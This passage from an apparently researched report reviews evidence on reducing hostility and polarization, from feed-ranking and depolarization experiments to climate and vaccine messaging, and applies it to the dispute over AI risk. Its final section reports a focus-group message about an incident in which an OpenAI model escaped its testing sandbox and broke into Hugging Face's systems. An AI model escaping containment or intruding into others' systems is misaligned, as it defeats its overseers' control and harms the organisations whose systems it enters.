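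| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

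Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, the differences must have come from either the hostile posts or chance. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Stanford University (2025) likened the two-point improvement to the change in Americans' attitudes over about three years. Iyengar and colleagues' figures for the years to 2008 imply a similar rate, roughly three-quarters of a point a year. But two points on a 100-point scale is a small change. In the later survey, the confidence intervals almost reach zero, and the changes in anger and sadness had disappeared. Nobody knows whether the extra warmth would have lasted or grown if the feeds had stayed different for a year.

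It is also puzzling that removing nearly all hostile posts changed warmth about as much as adding a much smaller number. Perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect, or the estimates are too imprecise to compare. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so they may have differed from what people usually saw.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which complicates the idea that contempt spreads because it earns approval. Milli and colleagues also report that attempts to replicate earlier findings on emotion and engagement had mixed results. Reordering the feeds did not detectably change how often participants used X or how often they reposted or liked posts. A platform might therefore be able to show less hostility without losing much activity, though the study could have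 missed a small loss.

Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election campaign found no effect on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but Milli and colleagues report that the switch had no significant effect on affective polarization, measured between two weeks and three months later. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, showing users fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from people who shared their politics, did not change political attitudes either.

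These results need not contradict the experiment on X. Showing the newest posts first changes many things about a feed. It increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram, but it also reduced uncivil content on Facebook, and these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile posts. They also measured feelings during the week of changed feeds and the day after it ended, so an effect like theirs might have faded by the time the Facebook and Instagram researchers took measurements. The studies also covered different platforms and elections.

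None of the experiments could show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everybody. Authors who stopped gaining readers through outrage might write differently, and those who stayed angry might leave for another site. An experiment on a few thousand people cannot detect these changes because everyone else keeps posting as before.

From this we can conclude only that hostile posts about AI probably make readers feel slightly colder towards the people attacked, at least for a few days. The effect could be larger than it was for political parties, because Americans already have firm feelings about Democrats and Republicans but may have hardly any about accelerationists. It could also be smaller, because few people belong to an AI camp and would be offended by an insult to it. Researchers could test this with Piccardi's method, using posts that insult AI's supporters or opponents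 in place of partisan ones.

### What forum rules can change

Most forums give readers one vote per comment, to express both whether it is good and whether they agree with it. Suppose 80 of a forum's 100 readers think AI is dangerous, and a sceptic posts a careful argument that it isn't. If everyone votes by whether they agree, the comment ends up at −60 and few people see it, while a sneer at sceptics might end up at +60.

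LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, lets readers vote on a comment's overall quality separately from whether they agree with it. The quality vote affects how prominently the comment appears. Suppose 80 readers worried about AI risk and 20 sceptics vote on a sceptic's comment. If the worried readers all disagree with it and the sceptics all agree, it scores −60 for agreement. But if 50 of the worried readers think the argument is good and join the sceptics in voting for its quality, while the other 30 vote against it, it scores +40 for quality. The comment stays visible, and its author learns that people disagreed but valued the contribution.

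The evidence that separate votes for argument quality and agreement reduce contempt is indirect. In Brady and colleagues' second experiment, people learned to post neutral tweets when their network rewarded those tweets, so a vote that rewarded careful argument could plausibly teach people to argue carefully. But readers may think an argument is good because they agree with it, and then the two scores would rise and fall together. They may also find a clever insult well written. And newcomers can still see from the agreement score which opinions are popular.

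A forum could test the second vote by adding it to a random half of its discussions. Researchers would then compare how often people insulted each other, how visible minority views were, and whether the people who posted them came back. Comparing LessWrong with Reddit would not isolate the vote's effect, because the two sites attract different people and have different moderators.

A simpler measure is to remind people of the rules. J. Nathan Matias (2019) tested this in 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community, displaying the rules at the top of some discussions chosen at random. In those discussions, newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and about 70 per cent more newcomers took part. This is good evidence that visible rules can improve behaviour in a well-moderated forum that wants civil discussion. It is weaker evidence for communities whose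 members come to mock the other side, where a rule against mockery would need moderators willing to enforce it.

Zhang and colleagues found that both sides of the AI conflict on Reddit used reporting and voting against each other, and that some communities banned people for belonging to others. These bans may protect members from harassment, but they also remove the people most likely to object when someone insults the other side. Zhang and colleagues recommend that platforms review these bans, watch for calls for coordinated voting, and treat criticism of AI differently from attacks on the people who support or oppose it. Under the last recommendation, a moderator would leave up a post arguing that image generators exploit artists, but remove one calling everyone who uses the generators a thief.

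## What has reduced hostility between political opponents

A method that reduces dislike between opponents may not narrow their disagreement, and vice versa. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, most participants were satisfied with their opponents even though the two sides still disagreed widely. Much of the evidence on reducing dislike comes from experiments with American Democrats and Republicans, not from the dispute over AI.

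### Twenty-five short treatments

The largest test began as a contest, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. Academics and campaigners submitted 252 ideas for improving Americans' attitudes to the other party and to democracy, and the organizers chose 25 with the help of an expert panel. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested all 25 on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, randomly assigning each person to one short online treatment or a control group.

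Participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer and divided 50 cents, supplied by the researchers, with a stranger who supported it. The researchers combined the two results into an animosity score from 0 to 100, on which the control group averaged 68.1. Twenty-three of the 25 treatments lowered animosity, and the average reduction was about 5 points, roughly as much as American partisans' dislike had grown in eight years. The treatments also raised the average gift to the stranger from 17.6 cents to 19.8, so they changed how people divided real money as well as what they said.

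| What participants did | Change in animosity |
|---|---|
| Watched pairs of people with opposing views get on well | −10.5 |
| Read that most people in both parties are tired of conflict stirred up by the media | −10.2 |
| Read that both parties share an American identity | −9.2 |
| Watched people describe what others may miss about them | −9.0 |
| Read that everyone has the same moral foundations but applies them differently | −5.1 |
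| Saw how much the parties' views on eight policies overlap | −3.4 |
| Read that opponents' views come from personal experiences of suffering | −2.1 |
| Imagined what they would believe if they had been born into other circumstances | −1.8 |
| Read that peaceful protest works better than violence | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Read that their own party would dominate politics for years | +0.6 (not significant) |

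The four strongest treatments either showed likeable individuals or emphasized an identity both parties share. Even the best of them left people's hostility at about 58, still on the hostile side of the midpoint.

Two of the weaker treatments attributed political beliefs to factors such as a friend's murder or the circumstances of someone's birth. Unlike a diagnosis of illness, these explanations are kind, but they too explain a belief by its causes instead of its reasons, and they did little to reduce dislike.

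Liking opponents better did not reliably improve other attitudes. The message about a tired majority increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. Across the 25 treatments, the effect on animosity was almost uncorrelated with the effect on support for political violence (−0.02) and moderately correlated with the effect on bias in judging politicized facts, such as who lawfully won an election (0.45). Warmer feelings may therefore help opponents agree on facts, but only five treatments significantly reduced that bias.

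### How quickly the effects fade

About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again. They followed up ten of the successful treatments, including the seven strongest, and six of the ten still detectably reduced animosity. On average, 32 per cent of the original effect remained.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies, which had lowered animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of that reduction disappeared within a week, which would leave about 1.4 points. After two weeks, almost nothing remained. Voelkel and colleagues may have found a larger remaining effect because they mostly followed up their strongest treatments.

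Holliday and colleagues then tested two ways to make the reduction in hostility larger or longer-lasting. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment later. Neither approach made a substantial difference. They conclude that lasting change probably depends on how political leaders behave and on the incentives that reward conflict. That is plausible, but the failure of short treatments does not show that reforms aimed at leaders would succeed.

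Longer activities may have longer-lasting effects. In *Defusing political animosity in the United States*, Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025) had Democrats and Republicans cooperate in an online quiz game. Joshua Greene, one of the game's creators, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the effects of one hour-long session last at least a month and often up to four. Voelkel and colleagues also tested a cooperative trivia quiz among their 25 treatments, and its immediate effect was an unremarkable 3 to 5 points. Relying on a partner for an hour may do more than doing so for a few minutes, but the studies also differed in other ways.

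### Correcting beliefs about the other side

People often think their opponents are more extreme and more hostile than they are. Fernbach (2022) reviews research on these misperceptions, including the belief that opponents view one's own side negatively, and suggests that they come from thinking in categories, oversimplifying and strong emotion. *Repairing cognitive distortions in political divides* (Santos, Garton and Zaki, 2026) cites studies in which American partisans thought their opponents were twice as likely to support undemocratic practices as they were, and at least three times as likely to support political violence.

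Correcting people's beliefs about how their opponents see them can reduce hostility, at least briefly. Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments, one of which was a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side dehumanized them less than they had expected and was less extreme on immigration. The video ranked fifth for reducing animosity and first for reducing support for partisan violence, which fell by 2.8 points from an already low average of 10.8. Because the video made both corrections, the result doesn't show which one mattered, and viewers may simply have warmed to the people in it.

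Correcting one misperception about opponents rarely corrects others. Santos and colleagues report that when people learn that their opponents dislike them less than they thought, they do not become more accurate about those opponents' support for democracy. The effects of corrections also weaken when people hear conflicting information, as they usually do outside an experiment.

For *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked roughly 700 Americans what share of each party approved of wrongs such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, participants guessed 23 per cent for the other party and 13 per cent for their own. The true figure was below 5 per cent in both parties, according to Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*. Since participants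 also guessed too high for their own party, part of the error probably comes from a general difficulty in estimating small percentages. Offering 50 cents for an accurate guess made no significant difference.

In another of their experiments, 810 people read about a teammate for a puzzle contest and could ask for a different one. When the teammate was a political opponent, 16.7 per cent asked to switch. The figure was 9.8 per cent among people who also read that the opponent condemned six basic wrongs. When the teammate was an ally, it was 5.8 per cent. The information about the opponent's moral views also removed the difference in how much people dehumanized opponents and allies.

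Puryear and colleagues measured dehumanization partly by asking whether someone was rational or lacked self-restraint, which comes close to measuring whether people pathologize an opponent. Participants judged an opponent less harshly after learning that the person shared their basic values, even though they learned nothing about how the person reasoned. If the same happens in other disputes, some people who call an opponent irrational may really be doubting that opponent's decency.

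Much of the benefit may come from learning anything that makes an opponent seem ordinary. In a further experiment with 600 people, the average dehumanization score was 4.13 when participants knew only the opponent's politics. It fell to 3.30 when they also learned that the opponent enjoyed the same everyday activities, such as listening to music, and to 2.99 when they instead learned that the opponent condemned the six wrongs. Learning about shared activities therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the reduction that learning about the condemnation did. Puryear and colleagues did not test how long any of these effects last.

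### Meeting a likeable opponent

The most effective of Voelkel's treatments was originally a brewery's advertisement. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes the advertisement, in which six people first state their views separately on subjects such as feminism and climate change. They then build a bar counter in pairs, without knowing that they disagree. After watching recordings of each other's views, they can leave or stay to talk over a beer, and all three pairs stay.

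Real conversations can also reduce hostility, although they may go badly, whereas an advertiser can choose which meetings to show. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, people who had talked with a supporter of another party felt more sympathy for such supporters than people still waiting for their turn did, by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale. That is about as large a share of the scale as the advertisement's effect. Participants also became more willing to discuss politics with opponents. The conversations reduced polarization less when the two people disagreed.

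That last result complicates any explanation of why meetings help. Supporters of opposing parties usually disagree, so the effect of meeting a supporter of the other party is hard to separate from the effect of hearing an opposing view.

### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot to separate party from opinion. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers randomly assigned both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed.

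Affective polarization here is the gap between how warmly a person rates their own party and how warmly they rate the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares three groups with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them. The last two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot's role | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to have more |
|---|---|---|---|
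| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Participants in these groups did not change their own positions on the issue, but those who talked to an opponent who agreed with them thought the parties were 9.6 points closer on it than the comparison group did. Kim and colleagues argue that this happened because people learn from the surprise of a conversation that breaks the expected link between party and opinion. Talking to an opponent who disagreed, which offered no such surprise, had no clear effect among participants who correctly recognized the chatbot's position.

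Of the two surprises, only an opponent who agreed clearly reduced hostility, making people 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. The main effect of an ally who disagreed was to make people 2.3 points colder towards their own party. That lowers polarization as the researchers measured it, but it does not mean people treat opponents better.

The comparison group may also make the effects look larger than they were. Kim and colleagues had this group talk with an ally because most political conversation takes place between people who agree. If talking with an ally made people more partisan, that would account for some of the difference between the groups. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't rule this out.

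When 1,627 participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, only one of the effects on polarization remained. People who had talked to an ally who disagreed with them still thought their own party was further from their view on the issue.

### Why people avoid such programmes

Researchers usually pay people to take part in these experiments, but a programme outside the laboratory needs volunteers. Santos and colleagues point out that partisans may not want to change, unlike patients who go to therapy for relief. They also cite evidence that people avoid political opponents partly because they wrongly expect unpleasant conversations. In one study, participants expected a conversation with an opponent to be much less pleasant than one with someone who shared their views, but found it just as enjoyable and informative.

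The chatbot experiment suggests that this reluctance is not always mistaken. All three groups that encountered a surprise or an opponent were less satisfied with their conversations than the group that agreed with an ally. The conversation that reduced hostility most was only slightly less satisfying, but it left participants noticeably less willing to have another.

Some people also have a reason to stay angry. Santos and colleagues accept that outrage can move people to volunteer or protest, and that calming them may weaken their cause. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might reasonably worry that friendlier relations with AI companies would make a campaign less urgent. Santos and colleagues think animosity does harm when it rests on false beliefs about opponents, which does not rule out anger at what opponents actually do.

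An opinion article proposes borrowing from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to notice and test distorted thoughts. People might learn to question their assumptions about opponents in general, instead of having them corrected one at a time. Patients typically need 12 to 20 weeks of this therapy, far longer than a short online treatment. The article does not report a trial.

Applying the proposal to the AI debate would require care. Santos and colleagues say they do not regard political animosity as a mental illness, but their list of distortions includes "catastrophizing", or expecting disaster on weak grounds. A course that taught people to distrust predictions of an AI disaster would take a side in the dispute. A course could avoid this by covering only beliefs about opponents, such as the belief that all accelerationists would welcome human extinction.

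### Which methods might work between AI camps

We can only infer how well these interventions would work between AI camps. Voelkel and colleagues advise caution in applying their results beyond American partisans. Most people belong to no AI camp, so a programme for the general public might have little hostility to reduce. Researchers, campaigners, company staff and active members of online communities are more likely to need one.

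Unexpected agreement looks promising because people who disagree on one question about AI may agree on another. Torres and Yudkowsky, for example, both want to halt AI development despite their opposing philosophies. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher who both want outside testing of AI models could argue for it together. If agreement works because it is surprising, their joint argument would reduce hostility most among people who had assumed that the two fields wanted different things, and little among colleagues who already knew otherwise.

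Statements of shared values might also help, since some people in the dispute doubt their opponents' decency. Andreessen calls deaths from delay a form of murder, and Clarke finds accelerationists vaguely psychopathic. Without giving up any policy, an accelerationist could say that human extinction would be a disaster, and a safety campaigner could say that it matters if people die while waiting for a cure. But the statements would have to be sincere, and in a small community people may know each other's past remarks too well to accept a vague reassurance.

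Correcting the false beliefs that ethics and safety researchers hold about each other would first require a survey of both fields to find out what they actually think. The results would reduce hostility only if researchers learned that the other side viewed them more kindly than they had expected, which might not be the case among people who have already insulted each other in public.

Contact could be more useful here because the camps are small. Researchers may meet the same opponents at conferences for years, and many already use the vocabulary of both ethics and safety. Repeating a short treatment added little in Holliday and colleagues' experiment, but working on a joint project with someone is different from seeing a message twice. The quiz game results give some reason to expect that long cooperation would do more.

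But friendship would not remove conflicts over money and jobs. A safety researcher may come to like an investor and still support a law that would cost the investor millions. Liking a company's engineers may not soften someone's view of its chief executive, either. *Interventions to Reduce Animosity*, a review of work on political parties, notes that most studies do not specify whether they concern the other party's leaders or its voters. That distinction matters in the AI dispute because a few famous people speak for each camp. If much of the contempt comes from them, persuading a handful to stop calling their opponents cultists could do more than a programme for their followers.

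## What has narrowed disagreement over climate, vaccines and other risks

Researchers have tried to bring people's beliefs about risks closer together as well as reduce hostility, mainly in disputes over climate change and vaccines. Some changed the message, and others changed the speaker or the setting where people discussed the evidence. Several methods shifted opinion a little without narrowing the gap, because both sides moved in the same direction by about the same amount.

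### Evidence alongside a more welcome remedy

Kahan argues that people judge evidence of a danger partly by the remedy it seems to call for. Someone who admires industry has a motive to doubt climate science if accepting it means accepting limits on industry. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested whether a different remedy would make such people more open to the evidence.

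About 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, read the same scientific article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought, so the risks would last for more than 1,000 years even if emissions stopped immediately. Each participant had first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists demanded stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third, included for comparison, was about a local rule on paying for traffic lights. Good Authority's *You can change the minds of climate change skeptics* notes that neither climate story gave readers any more logical reason to believe or doubt the article than the traffic-light story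 did.

Hierarchical individualists, who tend to dismiss climate risks, and egalitarian communitarians, who tend to emphasize them, disagreed less about the article's soundness after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits. An early draft of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, shows that hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations sounder and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations less sound.

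However, the gap after the geoengineering story was about the same as after the traffic-light story. In the American sample, the story about emission limits widened the gap and the geoengineering story did not. Kahan and colleagues reply that people usually hear about climate science while others are arguing over what to do, so real life has no equivalent of the traffic-light condition. This is a fair point, but it supports only the modest conclusion that evidence divides people more when it comes with a remedy only one side likes.

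The experiment did not significantly narrow the gap in beliefs about climate change itself. Participants answered straight after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect on their view of the article lasted. The results were evidence against a common fear that talk of geoengineering makes people complacent. "We found exactly the opposite," Kahan says in the World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015). But readers of the geoengineering story were only 0.13 standard deviations more concerned about climate change than readers of the traffic-light story.

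Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objects that the story misrepresented scientific opinion. The published paper describes geoengineering as a supplement to cutting emissions, but the scientists in the story called it a more effective alternative to stricter limits. Agreement won by promising an easier remedy than experts offer may not last once people find out.

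Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI. Participants would read a story about either halting AI development or using AI to build better defences, and then read the same report of a dangerous model. If Kahan is right, people who want rapid progress should take the report more seriously after the story about defences.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Campaigners have often told the public that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to read this message, a longer version or an unrelated text. Before reading, participants thought on average that about 85 per cent of scientists agreed.

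The message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations but had much less effect on their own beliefs. Belief that humans are the main cause of climate change rose by 0.10 standard deviations, worry rose by 0.05, and support for public action hardly changed. The longer version, which added that 88 per cent of scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

People on the political right started with less accurate estimates of what scientists believe, so they corrected them slightly more than people on the left did. This narrowed the gap between the two sides' estimates a little. The gap in people's own beliefs can't have narrowed much, since those beliefs barely changed. Other studies have detected the effect on estimates days or weeks later.

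People who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates, and by more than people who trusted them did. This makes the backfire that Cook and Lewandowsky found among Americans who strongly support free markets look like an exception. But the sample may have included few committed sceptics, because the researchers recruited participants through social media, 68 per cent had a university degree and only 362 were American.

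A truthful consensus message about AI would have to be much weaker, because researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary enormously. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that climate science spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and that AI safety advocates are still working on one. Advocates could truthfully say that many researchers take the danger seriously, but sceptics could also truthfully say that many think it overstated, and Field's small survey supports both statements.

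### Eleven treatments in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 short treatments proposed by behavioural scientists. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of the treatments or to a control group that read a literary passage. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their belief in the danger of climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share climate information online. They could also do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

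The effects were small. Belief rose most, by 2.3 points, when participants read about recent disasters in their own country and wrote about the effects of climate change on their community. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when they wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. No treatment increased tree planting, and some reduced it.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the treatments brought liberals and conservatives closer together, using data from 51,224 of these participants in 60 countries. The study split each country's sample at that country's own political midpoint. The table shows the averages for untreated participants, then the number of treatments that had a clear effect.

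| | Liberals | Conservatives | Treatments that raised it in both groups | Treatments that lowered it among conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0–100) | 80.7 | 74.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Policy support (0–100) | 70.5 | 67.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Trees planted (0–8) | 5.02 | 5.09 | 0 | 8 |

Five treatments strengthened both groups' belief in the danger, but none detectably affected one group's beliefs more than the other's, so the gap between them remained.

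The tree-planting results are more troubling. Without any treatment, conservatives planted as many trees as liberals. Eight treatments reduced the number conservatives planted, while only four reduced the number liberals planted. Longer treatments probably caused some of the decline by leaving less time for the task, but that would not obviously affect conservatives more. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives lose interest in a practical task when someone presents it as a solution to climate change. If so, a campaign can politicize something both sides were willing to do.

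A treatment that used gloomy scientific facts to provoke fear and other negative emotions had the most mixed results. It increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other treatment, but it lowered conservatives' support for climate policies. A campaign judged by online shares would therefore have chosen the treatment that widened the gap over policy.

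The researchers took all these measurements in a single session. About 36 per cent of those who finished the study are also missing from the political comparison, and they may have differed from the rest.

### Speakers from the audience's own side

An earlier experiment by Kahan's group, published in 2010, varied the speakers instead of the message. More than 1,500 Americans read arguments for and against giving schoolgirls a vaccine for human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. The researchers attributed the arguments to invented experts whose photographs and book titles suggested particular values. Readers polarized most when each expert took the expected side. They polarized much less when the experts swapped sides, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their values. Kahan and colleagues cite this result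 as evidence that a varied set of speakers can reduce polarization.

Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw Donald Trump and other Republicans endorse the vaccine were 7 per cent more inclined to get vaccinated than those who saw Democrats endorse it. Larsen and colleagues (2023) then tested whether such an endorsement changed behaviour. They spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements in which Trump recommended the vaccine, and showed them in 1,014 counties chosen at random from those with low vaccination rates. They estimate that the advertisements led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations, at a cost of about $1 each, but the estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

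Part of the explanation may be that support from an unexpected ally is better evidence. Suppose a Republican voter gives even odds that a proposed AI safety law is needed. She thinks a Democratic senator would be 90 per cent likely to support it if it is needed and 70 per cent likely if it isn't, because Democrats tend to like regulation. For a Republican senator, her estimates are 50 per cent and 10 per cent. The Democrat's support should raise her confidence that the law is needed to only 56 per cent, while the Republican's should raise it to 83 per cent.

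The advantage lasts only while the audience still sees the speaker as being on its side. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, came to accept climate science and proposed a carbon tax. He lost his party's primary in 2010, though climate change was not the only issue. If voters decide that such a politician has changed sides, they will treat his next statement on the subject as they would an opponent's.

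Bristow and colleagues recommend that people in the AI debate act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side. They did not test this, but they expect it to help group members who privately have doubts and wrongly think they are alone. They also point out that surprising validators become rarer as opinions line up with group membership, so the method becomes harder to use as the need for it grows.

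A speaker can also persuade people of a danger without winning their trust on what to do about it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents took Elon Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

### Discussion among ordinary citizens

In a deliberative poll, organizers recruit a representative sample of the public and give everyone balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method, and in September 2021 his team held an online event on climate and energy called America in One Room. It had 962 participants, and a control group of 671 answered the surveys without joining the discussions.

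Participants' average answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Support for stronger climate action grew, including among Republicans, and Democrats became more open to new kinds of nuclear plants. When both parties become more favourable to a policy, the gap between them shrinks only if the more doubtful party moves further, which it has more room to do.

In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters together near Dallas for a similar event, a long weekend on five issues, including the environment. Compared with a control group, the participants became less polarized in both their policy views and their feelings about the other party. They also voted differently from the control group a year later, which is evidence of lasting effects but does not show that the parties' views stayed closer together.

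Discussion can also divide people. In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together small groups of mostly liberal people from Boulder, Colorado, and mostly conservative people from Colorado Springs to discuss subjects that included a treaty on global warming. The liberal groups, which already favoured a treaty, came to favour it more strongly, and the conservative groups, which had been neutral, came to oppose it. Unlike the groups in a deliberative poll, these were made up of like-minded people and had no briefing material or experts, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

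Deliberative events on AI have mostly not covered catastrophic risk. In October 2023, Stanford and Meta held one with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but it was about how chatbots should behave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how a Harvard audience answered questions about extinction before and after a book talk in March 2026, but this was a single audience that was already worried, so the results could not show whether discussion brings opposing groups closer to agreement. The 2023 project with forecasters did bring opponents together, but most of their disagreement remained.

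A deliberative poll on catastrophic risk would need briefing material that both sides considered fair. This would be hard to write because experts' estimates of the risk run from below 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Organizers would also have to divide the time between facts and values. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought on average that 57 per cent of the attention in policy debates should go to science and 42 per cent to the public's values.

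### How two vaccines reached the public

Kahan thinks it is easier to keep a risk from becoming a sign of group membership than to reverse the process later. In a 2013 article in *Science*, he supports this view by comparing how two vaccines reached the public.

Hepatitis B and HPV are both viruses that can spread through sex and cause cancer. American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. State health officials required it for school with little public argument, parents heard about it from their children's doctors, and more than 90 per cent of young children eventually received it.

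The HPV vaccine went on sale in 2006, at first only for girls and young women. Its maker, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard about it from politicians and partisan news programmes, as part of a quarrel over sex and parental rights. By 2012, only about a third of teenage girls had completed the course. Kahan blames the way the vaccine was introduced, and argues that officials could have avoided the conflict by introducing it as they had the hepatitis B vaccine.

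His explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot confirm it. Doctors gave the hepatitis B vaccine to babies but recommended the HPV vaccine for girls of 11 or 12, an age at which parents are more likely to connect it with sex. Hepatitis B can also pass from mother to child at birth, so parents have a reason to vaccinate that is unrelated to the child's future behaviour. Partisan cable news and the internet also grew between 1991 and 2006. Any of these differences could have caused some of the conflict even if Merck had never approached a legislator.

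A vaccine introduced quietly can still become controversial later. In December 2025, a federal advisory committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, had appointed the committee's members. When officials adopt a measure without much debate, the public may also understand little about why it was needed, and people may reasonably resent having had no say.

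The comparison suggests acting early on AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI had not yet become a strongly polarizing issue. Where it still isn't one, professional bodies and technical agencies might be able to set safety standards before parties take sides, much as some state legislators kept early AI bills out of older disputes. The federal fight over AI regulation has already made this harder in the United States. The early hepatitis B programme also depended on doctors whom most parents trusted, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

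### Tests of messages about AI risk

The consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI risk itself on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. While listening, participants in these "dial tests" turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the client who commissioned the sessions or give the number of participants.

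The July message used the warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei that liberals found more convincing than conservatives did. Musk had campaigned for Trump in 2024, but conservatives may have seen him as a businessman selling AI rather than as an ally. The sessions presented all three executives' warnings together, so they don't show how conservatives would have responded to his alone.

For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

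The new message began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the incident, followed by future catastrophes. It ended with specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Conservatives grudgingly accepted these measures and preferred them to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

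The incident may well have made the difference, but Engagious changed several things at once. In the August message, it also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups can show how people react and why, but they are too small to show how many Americans would react the same way. Participants can also influence each other, and Engagious measured their immediate reactions.

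Participants also rejected many claims in a competing script about the benefits of AI, such as large gains in health and longevity. Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, so the sessions do not show how the safety message would fare against strong ones. *Notes from the other existential risk* mentions one obvious reply to that message, that the hack happened in a test with the model's guardrails deliberately switched off. A better experiment would randomly assign a large sample to the executives' warnings, the incident, or the incident followed by that reply, and question people again a few weeks later.

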